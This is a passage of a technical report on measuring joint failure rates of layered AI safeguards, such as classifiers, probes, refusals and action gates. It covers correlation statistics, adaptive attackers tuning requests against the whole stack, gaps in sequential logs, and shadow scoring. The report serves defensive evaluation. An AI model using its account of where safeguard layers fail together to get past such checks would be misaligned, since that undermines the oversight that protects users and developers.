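# Measuring joint failure rates of AI safeguard layers on production traffic and red-team data

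## Layered safeguards and the two kinds of traffic they face

Companies that offer large language models to the public rarely rely on one mechanism to keep those models from helping with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or the making of weapons. A typical service combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. If the model can act on other computer systems, there are usually checks on its actions as well. Each safeguard is a *layer*, and the layers as deployed together, in their order, form a *stack*. A layer *misses* when it fails to stop a harmful request. Since one working layer is enough to stop a request, safety depends on the *joint pass-through rate*, which is the share of harmful requests that every layer misses.

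### One request on its way through a stack

Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands and call other software) to write a program that locks the files on a stranger's server, and then to launch it. An input classifier, usually a smaller model, first scores the prompt for harmfulness. If the score is above some threshold, the exchange ends before the main model responds. Otherwise, the main model receives the request, and its training may lead it to refuse. Some developers also run a *probe* at this point, a small classifier that works on the numbers the model computes internally rather than on the text. If the model complies, an output classifier scores the reply and can withhold it. Finally, a gate on agent actions can block the command that would launch the program. The gates that Yang (2026) studied in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* consist of 174 rules, each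 matching a pattern in the text of the proposed action, and several language models that judge the same action. Some deployments add a human reviewer after the gates.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption among the company's protections. Offline detection examines exchanges that have already happened. It may lead to a closed account, and it is a good source of information about misses, but this report does not count it as a layer because it comes too late to stop the request.

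Two components can amount to one layer if the second checks only what the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a probe scores all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a second classifier built from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The second classifier saves computation and reduces false alarms, but it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low to escalate.

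### The multiplication argument

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the second still stops 90% of those that get past the first, only 1% get past both. A third layer of the same quality reduces this to 0.1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, remark that developers rarely state this argument for stacking layers. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with assumed numbers, in which a model refuses 60% of a certain kind of attack, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of attacks get through.

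This holds only if the second layer catches the same share of the harmful requests that the first layer missed as it does of harmful requests in general. Statisticians call this independence, and the layers' separate miss rates don't show whether it holds. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests could have a joint pass-through rate anywhere from 0%, if they never miss the same request, to 10%, if they always do.

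Some reasons for overlap are obvious. A layer may never receive the relevant text. If the harmful instruction is in a document that the model retrieves later, an input classifier can't score it. In the illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues, adding an input classifier lowers the pass-through rate only from 80% to 76%. Two classifiers trained mostly on English can both miss harmful requests in Hindi typed in Latin letters. A judge model from the same family as the main model may fail on the same attacks. Building the layers separately, from different parts, might remove causes like these, but another cause of overlap would remain.

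### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs to one specification, the programs run in parallel, and a vote among their outputs determines the result. The expected gain in reliability comes from the same multiplication. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the premise that such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for an anti-missile system that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove faults the programs shared.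 Then all 27 ran on the same one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. The failure rates that Knight and Leveson tabulate imply that, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255. The gap is much larger for three or more programs failing together, which independence predicts on less than one input. This happened on 704 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

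The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, which counts against a shared education as the explanation. In one case, some programmers had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and they checked for an angle of zero but forgot the angle of 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson offered as one hypothesis that certain parts of any problem are more difficult and lead different people into the same mistakes.

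Proponents of N-version programming objected that the students had followed too casual a process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. They added that two programs can fail on the same input without having the same fault, which applies to safeguards too. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Redundancy still helped. According to the reply, groups of three voting programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, against 0.07% for single programs, a large gain but much smaller than multiplying the individual failure rates would predict.

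The pattern also appears in programs written by language models, which matters because many safeguard layers are language models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from twelve language models and found that voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain expected under independence. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 0.3.

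The mathematics behind this is short. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave every input *x* a number θ(*x*), the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on *x*. For safeguards, θ(*x*) is the chance that a layer picked at random from those a competent team might build misses the harmful request *x*. It measures how difficult the request is. Now grant the layers every kind of separateness: once the request is fixed, a miss by one layer has no bearing on a miss by another. Both then miss request *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the requests that arrive, written E, gives

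$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the product of the layers' separate miss rates. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero if all requests are equally hard and positive otherwise. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If each condition holds half the time, each coin lands tails half the time, yet both land tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. One coin's result is evidence about the condition, which affects the other coin's chance of landing tails. Similarly, a miss by the first layer is evidence that the request was hard.

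The effect can be far bigger than 0.01 with safeguards. In an invented example, 90% of harmful requests are easy, and any layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and any layer misses 82% of them. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful requests overall, but two layers together miss 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% we get by multiplying their miss rates. Ten layers would still let through about 1.4% of harmful requests, while multiplication gives one in ten billion.

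Eckhardt and Lee's model treats components as random draws from a single population, and its result describes the average over such draws. They note that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs. In a stack of safeguards, a pattern-matching rule and a language model hardly belong to one population. Inputs that are hard for the rule, such as unusual spellings, may be easy for the language model, so the pair's joint miss rate could be close to the product of their individual miss rates, or even below it. Theory gives good reason to doubt that layers fail independently, but how far a given pair departs from independence has to be measured.

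### False alarms add up

A harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it, but a harmless request is stopped if any one layer flags it. Yang therefore counts misses on actions that should be blocked separately from false alarms on actions that should be allowed. If two layers each stop 1% of harmless requests, the stack stops up to 2% of them. If both layers stop the same harmless requests, the total stays at 1%, so overlapping errors reduce false alarms, whereas they increase misses on harmful requests.

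False alarms limit how strict each layer can be. In the illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues, input and output guardrails together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests, which a commercial service is unlikely to accept. By comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for its final system. A developer who adds a layer may therefore have to loosen the others to keep false alarms acceptably low, which raises their miss rates.

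### Production traffic and red-team data

*Production traffic* consists of the requests that real users send to a deployed system. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so production traffic is useful for measuring false alarms but awkward for measuring misses. Some of the harmful requests are *incidental misuse*, in which someone asks plainly for something harmful without trying to get around the safeguards.

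*Red-team data* come from people or programs that a developer or outside tester engages to defeat the safeguards, including bug bounty participants, who earn money for the failures they find. Most of them are *adaptive attackers*, meaning they change their requests in response to what the safeguards do. But adaptive attackers also appear in production traffic, and red-team data can include undisguised requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed, for example, ran unmodified harmful prompts alongside their attacks for comparison.

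There is no reason to expect the same joint pass-through rate from production traffic and red-team data. Eckhardt and Lee's model averages over the usage distribution, the probabilities with which different inputs arrive, so a different mix of inputs gives a different joint rate even if the layers stay the same. If half of the harmful requests to the two invented layers are hard, instead of a tenth, each layer misses 42% and both miss the same 34%, up from 6.8%. But the ratio of the joint rate to the product of the individual miss rates falls from nearly seven to less than two. A developer therefore cannot carry over the joint rate from one source to the other, and cannot safely carry over the degree of overlap either. Miss rates can shift even without an attacker. The rule layer that Yang measured missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in one set of test cases and 52.9% in another, whose subject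 matter its rules did not target.

An adaptive attacker shifts the mix of requests and also drops the attempts that fail and develops the ones that nearly work, so the layers' mistakes determine which requests end up in the data. The resulting joint failure rate depends on the attacker's patience, budget and target as well as on the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that someone who tunes prompts against one safeguard at a time ends up with a different prompt for each. Those successes are evidence that a harmful goal is reachable past each safeguard individually, but they don't show whether any one prompt would pass them all. A prompt tuned to pass one filter might be easy for the next to catch. An attacker who works against the whole stack, however, is looking for requests that all the layers miss, and a low joint failure rate on incidental misuse doesn't show that the safeguards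 would stop such a person.

Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million inputs and used a reference program to identify every failure. A developer with production logs has no such reference, because a harmful request that passed every layer looks the same in the logs as a harmless one. Such requests are also rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the stack lets through 1% of the harmful requests, a million requests contain one joint failure on average. Red-team data contain many more because red-teamers deliberately look for them. Any measurement of a stack therefore has to establish how often all the layers fail together, on which traffic, and with how much uncertainty.

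## Statistics that describe failing together

Suppose a developer runs two layers, A and B, on the same 1,000 harmful requests and records which ones each layer misses. Each layer misses 100 requests, including 50 that both miss. These counts fill in a two-by-two table, and every statistic for a pair of layers is calculated from its four cells.

| | B misses | B stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
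| A stops | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each layer has to run on every request, including those the other layer stops, or some cells would stay empty. The developer also needs a rule for what counts as a miss, because some layers can refer a request to a human reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it. Yang had no data on what the reviewers would do, so he reported every result twice, once counting referrals as stops and once as misses.

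The joint pass-through rate in the table is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, compared with 1% under independence.

The *conditional miss rate* is the share of A's misses that B also misses, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. It is the natural number to use when deciding whether to add a layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed express the benefit of adding B as A's miss rate multiplied by one minus B's conditional miss rate. In the example, B lowers the pass-through rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 9 under independence. Correlation therefore reduces the benefit of a second layer, but eliminates it only if B misses everything A misses. The conditional rate also depends on which layer comes first. If A missed 5% of requests, B missed 10%, and B missed everything A missed, then B's conditional miss rate would be 100% and A's would be 50%.

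### Phi and its limits

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the layers' separate miss rates and $P$ their joint pass-through rate. *Phi* is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with a miss coded as 1 and a stop as 0:

$$\varphi = \frac{P - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

The numerator is the part of the joint rate that multiplication leaves out. In the example it is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, the denominator is 0.09, and phi is 0.44. Solving for the joint rate gives

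$$P = p_A p_B + \varphi\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

This is exact, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it applies only to two layers evaluating the same input. In a deployed sequence, a layer that adds text to the prompt or changes some of its characters changes the next layer's input.

Phi can equal 1 only if the two layers miss exactly the same requests, so their miss rates must be equal. If $p_A$ is the smaller rate, the largest possible value is

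$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}}$$

A layer that misses 5% of requests and one that misses 50% can't have a phi above 0.23. When phi is 0.23, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses and is useless as a backup, even though 0.23 looks like a weak correlation. Yang therefore reports both phi and phi divided by its maximum. Phi also has a lower limit. Two layers that each miss 10% of requests and never miss the same one have a phi of only −0.11, so an ideal pair of safeguards can look almost uncorrelated.

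### The coupling ratio, the odds ratio and the beta factor

The *coupling ratio* is the joint rate divided by the product of the separate rates, $P/(p_A p_B)$. In the example it is 5, so five times as many harmful requests get through as would if the layers failed independently. Its maximum is one divided by the larger miss rate. Two layers that each miss 10% can reach a ratio of 10, but two that each miss 60% can't exceed 1.67. A low ratio for a pair of weak layers may therefore just reflect their high miss rates.

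The *odds ratio* is the product of the two cells where the layers agree, divided by the product of the two where they disagree. Here it is (50 × 850)/(50 × 50) = 17. A value of 1 means the layers fail independently. The miss rates limit how large the coupling ratio can be, but they don't limit the odds ratio, which makes it convenient for comparing groups of requests that differ in difficulty.

Reliability engineers' standard measure for redundant equipment is the *beta factor*, β, the share of each component's failures that come from causes that disable all the components at once. The model treats the remaining failures as independent. It fits the example if a common cause defeats both layers on about 4.7% of requests and both miss by coincidence on another 0.3%. This makes β about 0.47, just below the conditional miss rate of 50%, and the two get closer as misses become rarer. The beta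 factor fits safeguards less well than it fits equipment such as pumps that share a power supply, because a power cut stops every pump, whereas a hard request may only raise each layer's chance of missing it.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Published evaluations often give only separate miss rates. These still limit the joint rate, whatever the relationship between the layers:

$$\max(0,\; p_A + p_B - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(p_A,\, p_B)$$

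The upper bound holds because the requests that both layers miss can't outnumber the requests that either layer misses on its own. For the lower bound, suppose A misses 60% of a set of attacks and B misses 75%. A stops 40% and B stops 25%, so together they stop at most 65%, and at least 35% get through. The joint miss rate is therefore between 35% and 60%, and multiplying the two miss rates gives 45%.

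The range is much less informative for reliable layers. If two layers each miss 0.1%, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from zero to 0.1%, and that upper bound is a thousand times the rate predicted by multiplying the individual rates. A developer with good reason to rule out negative dependence can raise the lower bound to the product, but this doesn't reduce the upper bound, which is the one that matters for safety.

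### Small correlations between rare misses

If both layers have the same miss rate $p$, the formula for the joint rate gives a coupling ratio of

$$\frac{P}{p^2} = 1 + \varphi\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

As misses become rarer, the last fraction grows without limit. Holding phi at 0.2 gives these values:

| Each layer's miss rate | Product | Joint rate | Coupling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
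| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.020% | 201 |

In the last row, multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives one harmful request in a million getting through, but the actual rate is about one in 5,000. The product shrinks with the square of the miss rate, while the contribution of phi shrinks only in proportion to the miss rate. When misses are very rare, the conditional miss rate is therefore roughly equal to phi. In this row, the second layer misses only 0.1% of all harmful requests but about 20% of those the first layer missed.

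This makes a finding of "no correlation" hard to rely on. For two layers that each miss 0.1%, phi would have to be below about 0.001 to keep the joint rate within twice the product. An experiment that can't distinguish a phi of zero from one of 0.05 can't rule out a joint rate 50 times the product. Yang planned to use a phi below 0.30 as a secondary criterion for independence, but had to discard it because two language-model judges with clearly related misses also passed.

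### Counting equivalent layers

A developer might prefer to know how many independent layers a stack is worth. Yang defines the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers* as

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here ln is the natural logarithm and $g$ is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_A p_B}$. The formula comes from solving $g^n = P$ for $n$, the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would produce the observed joint rate $P$. In the example, ln 0.05 / ln 0.10 is 1.30, so the second layer adds about a third of what an independent one would. Ecologists similarly express a community's diversity as the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse.

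If the misses of the more accurate layer all fall among those of the other, the joint rate equals the smaller miss rate. The count is then at its floor:

$$n_{\text{floor}} = \frac{\ln \min(p_A,\, p_B)}{\ln g}$$

The floor is 1 only if the miss rates are equal. With rates of 10% and 50%, the floor is 1.54, so a weaker layer that contributes nothing still seems to add about half a layer. Yang therefore reports the floor next to each count and rescales the count to (count − floor)/(number of layers − floor), which is 0 at the floor and 1 under independence. Even the rescaled count fails when one layer is very weak. A list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions had floors above 1.8, close to the 2 that independence would give.

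Different statistics can rank the same pairs of layers differently by dependence. In the table below, the first pair is the running example, and the second has much better layers. The third is the first pair after the developer has improved layer B to stop all 50 requests that only layer B used to miss.

| Miss rates (A, B) | Joint rate | B's conditional miss rate | Phi | Coupling ratio | Equivalent layers | Floor |
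|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.44 | 5 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1%, 1% | 0.25% | 25% | 0.24 | 25 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 10%, 5% | 5% | 50% | 0.69 | 10 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

From the first pair to the second, phi falls by almost half, the coupling ratio rises fivefold, and the equivalent count stays the same. But the second pair lets through a twentieth as many harmful requests as the first, which is what its users care about.

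The third pair shows the risk of improving layers one at a time. B's miss rate has halved, and any evaluation of B alone would show an improvement, but the stack lets through exactly the same requests as before. Phi and the coupling ratio have risen only because B no longer misses requests that A catches. Yang saw this in a real case, where extra rules cut a rule layer's miss rate by a fifth without stopping anything that had got past the judges. Phi and the equivalent count can help a developer choose which layers to combine, but only a direct count gives the joint rate of the finished stack.

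### How mixed traffic creates correlation

So far we have treated harmful requests as one population. In practice they come from different people with different aims, and pooling them can make the layers' failures correlated even if those failures are uncorrelated within each group of requesters.

Let a share $w$ of harmful requests be adversarial and the rest incidental misuse. Layer A misses a fraction $a_1$ of the adversarial requests and $a_0$ of the incidental ones, and layer B misses $b_1$ and $b_0$. Within each group the layers fail independently. The pooled rates are then

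$$p_A = w a_1 + (1-w)a_0, \qquad p_B = w b_1 + (1-w)b_0$$

$$P = w a_1 b_1 + (1-w)a_0 b_0$$

Multiplying $p_A$ by $p_B$ and subtracting the result from $P$ leaves

$$P - p_A p_B = w(1-w)(a_1 - a_0)(b_1 - b_0)$$

The left side is the numerator of phi. The right side is positive whenever both layers fail more often on the same group, zero if there is only one group or if either layer fails equally often on both, and negative when each layer fails more often on a different group.

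Suppose that 95% of harmful requests are incidental, and each layer misses 5% of them. The other 5% are adversarial, and each layer misses 60% of those. Overall, each layer misses 7.75%, so multiplying the two rates gives a predicted joint rate of 0.60%. The actual joint rate is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.60², or about 2.04%. Phi is 0.20 and the coupling ratio is 3.4, although the layers are independent within each group. The adversarial requests account for 88% of the joint misses.

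Changing only the adversarial share gives very different results for the same two layers:

| Adversarial share of harmful requests | Joint rate | Phi | Coupling ratio | Adversarial share of joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.61% | 0.06 | 2.0 | 59% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 0.20 | 3.4 | 88% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 0.36 | 2.9 | 97% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.34 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 100% | 36% | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |

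The phi of 0.20 therefore depends on the traffic as well as the layers. Testing on only attacks, or only incidental misuse, would give a phi of zero here. That result would be correct for the traffic tested, but it would mislead a developer who applied it to the mixture.

Statisticians have known about this effect for over a century. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* describes 100 male and 100 female hospital patients, of whom 30% of the men and 60% of the women die. Doctors try a new treatment on 80% of the men and 40% of the women. Even if the treatment does nothing, the combined records will show that 40% of treated patients died, compared with 52.5% of untreated patients. Yule used the phrase "illusory association" for a link that two attributes owe entirely to a third. The phrase fits safeguards less well than it fits the hospital, where the question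 is whether the treatment works, because the stack in the example really does let through 3.4 times as many requests as multiplying the layers' failure rates would predict. It would still be a mistake to conclude from this excess that the two layers share a defect.

The usual remedy is to build a separate table for each group. In the example the pooled odds ratio is 5.4, but it is exactly 1 within each group. If there are many groups, the Mantel–Haenszel method combines their tables into a common odds ratio:

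$$OR_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k m_k s_k / n_k}{\sum_k u_k v_k / n_k}$$

In group $k$, which has $n_k$ requests, both layers miss $m_k$, both stop $s_k$, only the first misses $u_k$, and only the second misses $v_k$. A common odds ratio near 1 suggests that differences between the groups explain the pooled correlation. A higher value is harder to interpret, because requests within a group may still vary in difficulty.

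The limiting case, in which every request is its own group, is the variance-of-difficulty argument of Eckhardt and Lee, whose model gives both components the same difficulty function. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended that model to components developed by different methods. If $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the chances that each kind of layer misses request $x$, and the layers fail independently once the request is fixed, the joint miss rate minus the product of the individual miss rates equals the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Different methods help to the extent that different requests are hard for each layer.

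A developer can't observe these chances directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate them with a model in which layer $d$ misses harmful task $i$ with probability

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_d + u_i)}}$$

Here $\alpha_d$ reflects how readily the layer misses things in general, and $u_i$ is the difficulty of the task, drawn from a normal distribution. The model assumes that layers fail independently once the task is fixed, so the phi it implies comes from difficulty alone. The difference between the observed phi and the implied phi is treated as the part difficulty doesn't explain. However, the model has only one difficulty scale for all layers. If some tasks are hard for two of the layers and easy for the rest, this would show up in the unexplained part, even if the two layers share no defect.

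Labeling errors can create correlation in the same way. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests, independently, but 1% of the requests the grader marked as harmful are actually harmless. Both layers will correctly allow nearly all of these harmless requests, and each request they both allow will count as a joint miss. The measured joint rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and phi rises from zero to about 0.5.

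Another error is to calculate phi from the layers' verdicts on all traffic. If 1% of requests are harmful and each of two layers stops 90% of those, independently of the other and without false alarms, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.90. It is high because both layers can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, not because they miss the same harmful requests.

### Three or more layers

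The joint rate of a larger stack is a chain of conditional miss rates:

$$P = p_1 \times p_{2|1} \times p_{3|1,2} \times \cdots$$

The term $p_{3|1,2}$ is the share of requests missed by the first two layers that the third also misses. It can't be calculated from tables that each cover only two layers. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of requests and every pair jointly misses 1%, so that all three phis are zero. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that all three layers miss 0.1% of requests, but the actual share could be anywhere from zero to 1%. If each pair instead jointly misses 5%, as in the running example, the share missed by all three can be anywhere from zero to 5%. The pairwise figures therefore can't show whether the third layer catches all of the requests that the first two miss or none of them.

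For $k$ layers, the joint rate is at most the smallest miss rate and at least the sum of the miss rates minus $k-1$, or zero if that is negative. The equivalent count also extends to $k$ layers, with $g$ as the geometric mean of all $k$ rates. The coupling ratio is less suitable for comparing stacks of different sizes. If three layers each miss 10% and together they miss 5%, the ratio is 50, ten times its value for the original pair, although the joint rate is the same.

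Each added layer usually helps less than the one before it, because hard requests make up a growing share of those that remain. In the earlier example with a hard tenth of requests, the first layer misses 10% of the requests that reach it, the second 68%, and the third 82%. Ten such layers together miss as many requests as only 1.86 independent ones would. The beta-factor model predicts even less benefit from adding layers, because no number of layers reduces the share of requests that its common cause lets through.

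Adding a safeguard layer can't increase the joint failure rate if the other layers stay the same, because any one layer can stop a request. But when redundant programs vote on an answer, adding more of them can make the system less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding program versions always improves reliability or whether there is a best number. On an input that 82% of programs get wrong, a majority of three is wrong 91% of the time.

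With five layers, each harmful request can produce any of 32 patterns of misses and stops. The ten pairwise tables summarise those patterns but don't determine how often all five layers miss together, so a developer who wants that rate has to record all five verdicts on the same request.

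## Logging what every layer would have decided

An ordinary safety log doesn't contain every layer's decision, because a stack stops processing a request as soon as one layer blocks it. If an input classifier rejects a prompt, the main model never answers, and the output classifier has nothing to score. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service as of October 2024, states that the customer in that case receives an error message and no completion.

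### What a sequential log can and can't give

Take the running example of 1,000 harmful requests, and suppose that layer A runs first and blocks whatever it flags. If a grader has labelled which requests were harmful, the log fills in only part of the two-by-two table:

| | B misses | B stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A stops | ? | ? | 900 |
| Total | ? | ? | 1,000 |

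This is enough to calculate A's miss rate (10%), B's conditional miss rate (50%) and the joint pass-through rate (5%). B's overall miss rate also depends on the 900 requests that never reached it. That rate is 5% if B would have stopped them all and 95% if it would have missed them all. Between these extremes, phi ranges from 0.69 to −0.69 and the coupling ratio from 10 to about 0.5, so the log is compatible with both strong positive and strong negative dependence.

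A developer can measure how much gets through the current stack without the missing verdicts, but may need them to predict the effect of changing it. If the log includes A's raw scores, the developer can work out the effect of making A stricter, because B has already judged every request that A would newly block. The developer can't do the same for making A more lenient or removing it, because B would then receive requests it has never judged.

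Even the joint rate needs labels, both for the requests that passed and for the blocked ones, some of which are false alarms.

A block can also leave gaps in the log later in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the company's API can retry a request on another Claude model after a safety classifier declines it. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation can then go straight to the fallback model. Those turns have no verdicts from the originally requested model's classifiers, even though a classifier has already flagged the conversation.

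### Cascades lose the other half of the table

In a cascade, a screen that uses little compute decides which exchanges go to a larger classifier that uses more, so the larger classifier's verdicts are missing for exchanges the screen doesn't escalate. At the 5.5% escalation rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the larger classifier never scores about 94.5% of exchanges. An earlier version of the system escalated about 10%.

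Suppose A is now the screen, B is the classifier that costs more to run, and the service blocks an exchange only if both flag it. B runs only on what A flags, so the log has B's results for 900 harmful exchanges but not for the 100 that A misses. The labelled log shows that 150 harmful exchanges get through, 100 because A didn't flag them and 50 because B cleared them. It doesn't show how many of the 100 B would have caught, so running B on all traffic and blocking whatever it flags could stop between zero and 100 more.

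Even when both components run, a log that keeps only their combined score can't show which of them would have flagged the exchange alone. For escalated exchanges, Anthropic's system adds the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

### Shadow scoring

The remedy is *shadow scoring*, which means running a layer on a request and recording its verdict without acting on it. The live stack still decides what happens to the user. A basic design has five steps:

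1. Select requests at random from all traffic, say one in 1,000, regardless of what any layer decides about them.
2. Select a larger share, say one in five, of the requests that a live layer flagged.
3. Run every layer on each selected request, including those the live stack skipped, with the same input and settings as in live use.
4. Record each request's probability of selection. Here it is 0.1% for an unflagged request and about 20.1% for a flagged one, which has two chances to enter the sample.
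5. Have a grader label the selected requests, and weight each by one divided by its probability. An unflagged request then counts as 1,000 requests and a flagged one as about five.

The random sample is needed because requests that no layer flags would otherwise have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. In a cascade, it is also the only source of the compute-intensive classifier's outputs on traffic that the screen did not flag. Flagged traffic is sampled too because harmful requests are concentrated in it.

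Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests arrive on a day with 10 million requests, and A again blocks what it flags. The random sample contains 10,000 requests, of which one is harmful on average. The flagged sample contains about 190 of the 950 harmful requests that the stack stopped. A stopped 180 of these, and B's shadow verdicts would show about 10 misses among those 180. Multiplying the 10 misses by five gives the 50 that belong in the table's empty cell.

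Without the weights, the combined sample would give a joint pass-through rate of about 0.03% instead of 5%, because it contains so few unflagged requests. Weighting corrects this on average, but the estimate is still very noisy. On about 19 days in 20, the sample would contain none of the 50 requests that both layers missed, and the estimate would be zero. On the remaining day it would typically contain one, which would count as 1,000 and push the estimate to about 50%. Shadow scoring recovers the missing verdicts with little compute, but estimating the joint rate precisely takes much more data or a better way of finding harmful requests.

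The developer of a cascade can do somewhat better by basing each exchange's probability of selection on the screen's score. For example, the developer might select one in ten of the exchanges just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of those with the lowest scores. Any such rule works if every exchange has a known probability of selection above zero.

Some commercial filters already support part of this. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes an annotate mode, in which certain optional filters flag content without blocking it, and a filter mode, in which they also block it. Switching a live filter to annotate mode on all traffic would remove its protection, whereas shadow scoring leaves the live layer in place. Anthropic ran its final classifier system in a shadow deployment on production traffic in December 2025 to measure how often it flagged requests, not how many harmful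 ones it missed.

### What each record should contain

Every sampled request needs one entry for each layer, plus some fields that apply to the request as a whole.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Request, conversation and account identifiers | Link repeated attempts, so that 200 variants of one prompt don't pass for 200 unrelated requests |
| Input that the layer received | Check whether the layers judged the same text |
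| Raw score | Recalculate misses at other thresholds |
| Threshold and decision | Reconstruct what the layer decided at the time |
| Action taken | Separate a flag from an actual block |
| Version requested and version served | Detect a change of model |
| Place in the order, and whether live or shadow | Explain why a live verdict is missing |
| Sampling probability | Weight the request correctly |
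| Status: completed, error, timeout or not run | Keep failures to run apart from passes |
| Outcome of any human review | Determine whether a referral stopped the request |

The identifiers depend partly on what customers send. Microsoft advises customers whose applications serve many people to pass a user parameter with each call. Without it, a thousand people using one company's chatbot may look like a single account.

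The input field matters because two layers can receive different parts of the same conversation. Azure's standard filters look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in the latest user message. If a request is spread over several messages, a layer that reads the whole conversation may catch it when such a filter would miss it, even if both are equally good at judging the text they get.

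### Errors, timeouts and refusals

Response codes don't reliably show what a safeguard decided. Anthropic's API returns a classifier refusal as an ordinary successful response with a special stop reason, while Azure returns an error for a blocked prompt. Logging successes as passes and errors as technical failures would misclassify both the refusal and the block. It would also miss a more dangerous case, in which Azure's filter is down or too slow and the request completes without filtering. The response then looks successful apart from an error object inside the filter result.

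A harmful request that gets through during a timeout of this kind should count toward the joint pass-through rate, because it did get past that layer. It should be left out of the estimate of how often the classifier misjudges requests, because it provides no evidence about the classifier's judgement. Timeouts can also cause joint failures. If two classifiers share servers, an overload may disable both at once, and a record that codes timeouts as passes would make it look as if both had misjudged the same requests.

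Leaving out failed calls can bias the results too. Yang ran his layers on 598 risky code snippets from another team's test set. A platform filter blocked all of one judge's responses in four batches, which removed 40 cases from the comparison. A filter seems more likely to block alarming content than mild content, so the remaining 558 cases are probably not a fair sample of the original set.

An experimenter can refuse to accept missing verdicts. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how much several defences against planted memories hindered AI agents on harmless conversations. Its test system retried failed calls and ended the run if a call still failed, so no message went unscreened. A live service can't stop for everyone whenever a call fails, so it has to choose between delaying the request, blocking it and letting it through.

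### Which model gave the verdict

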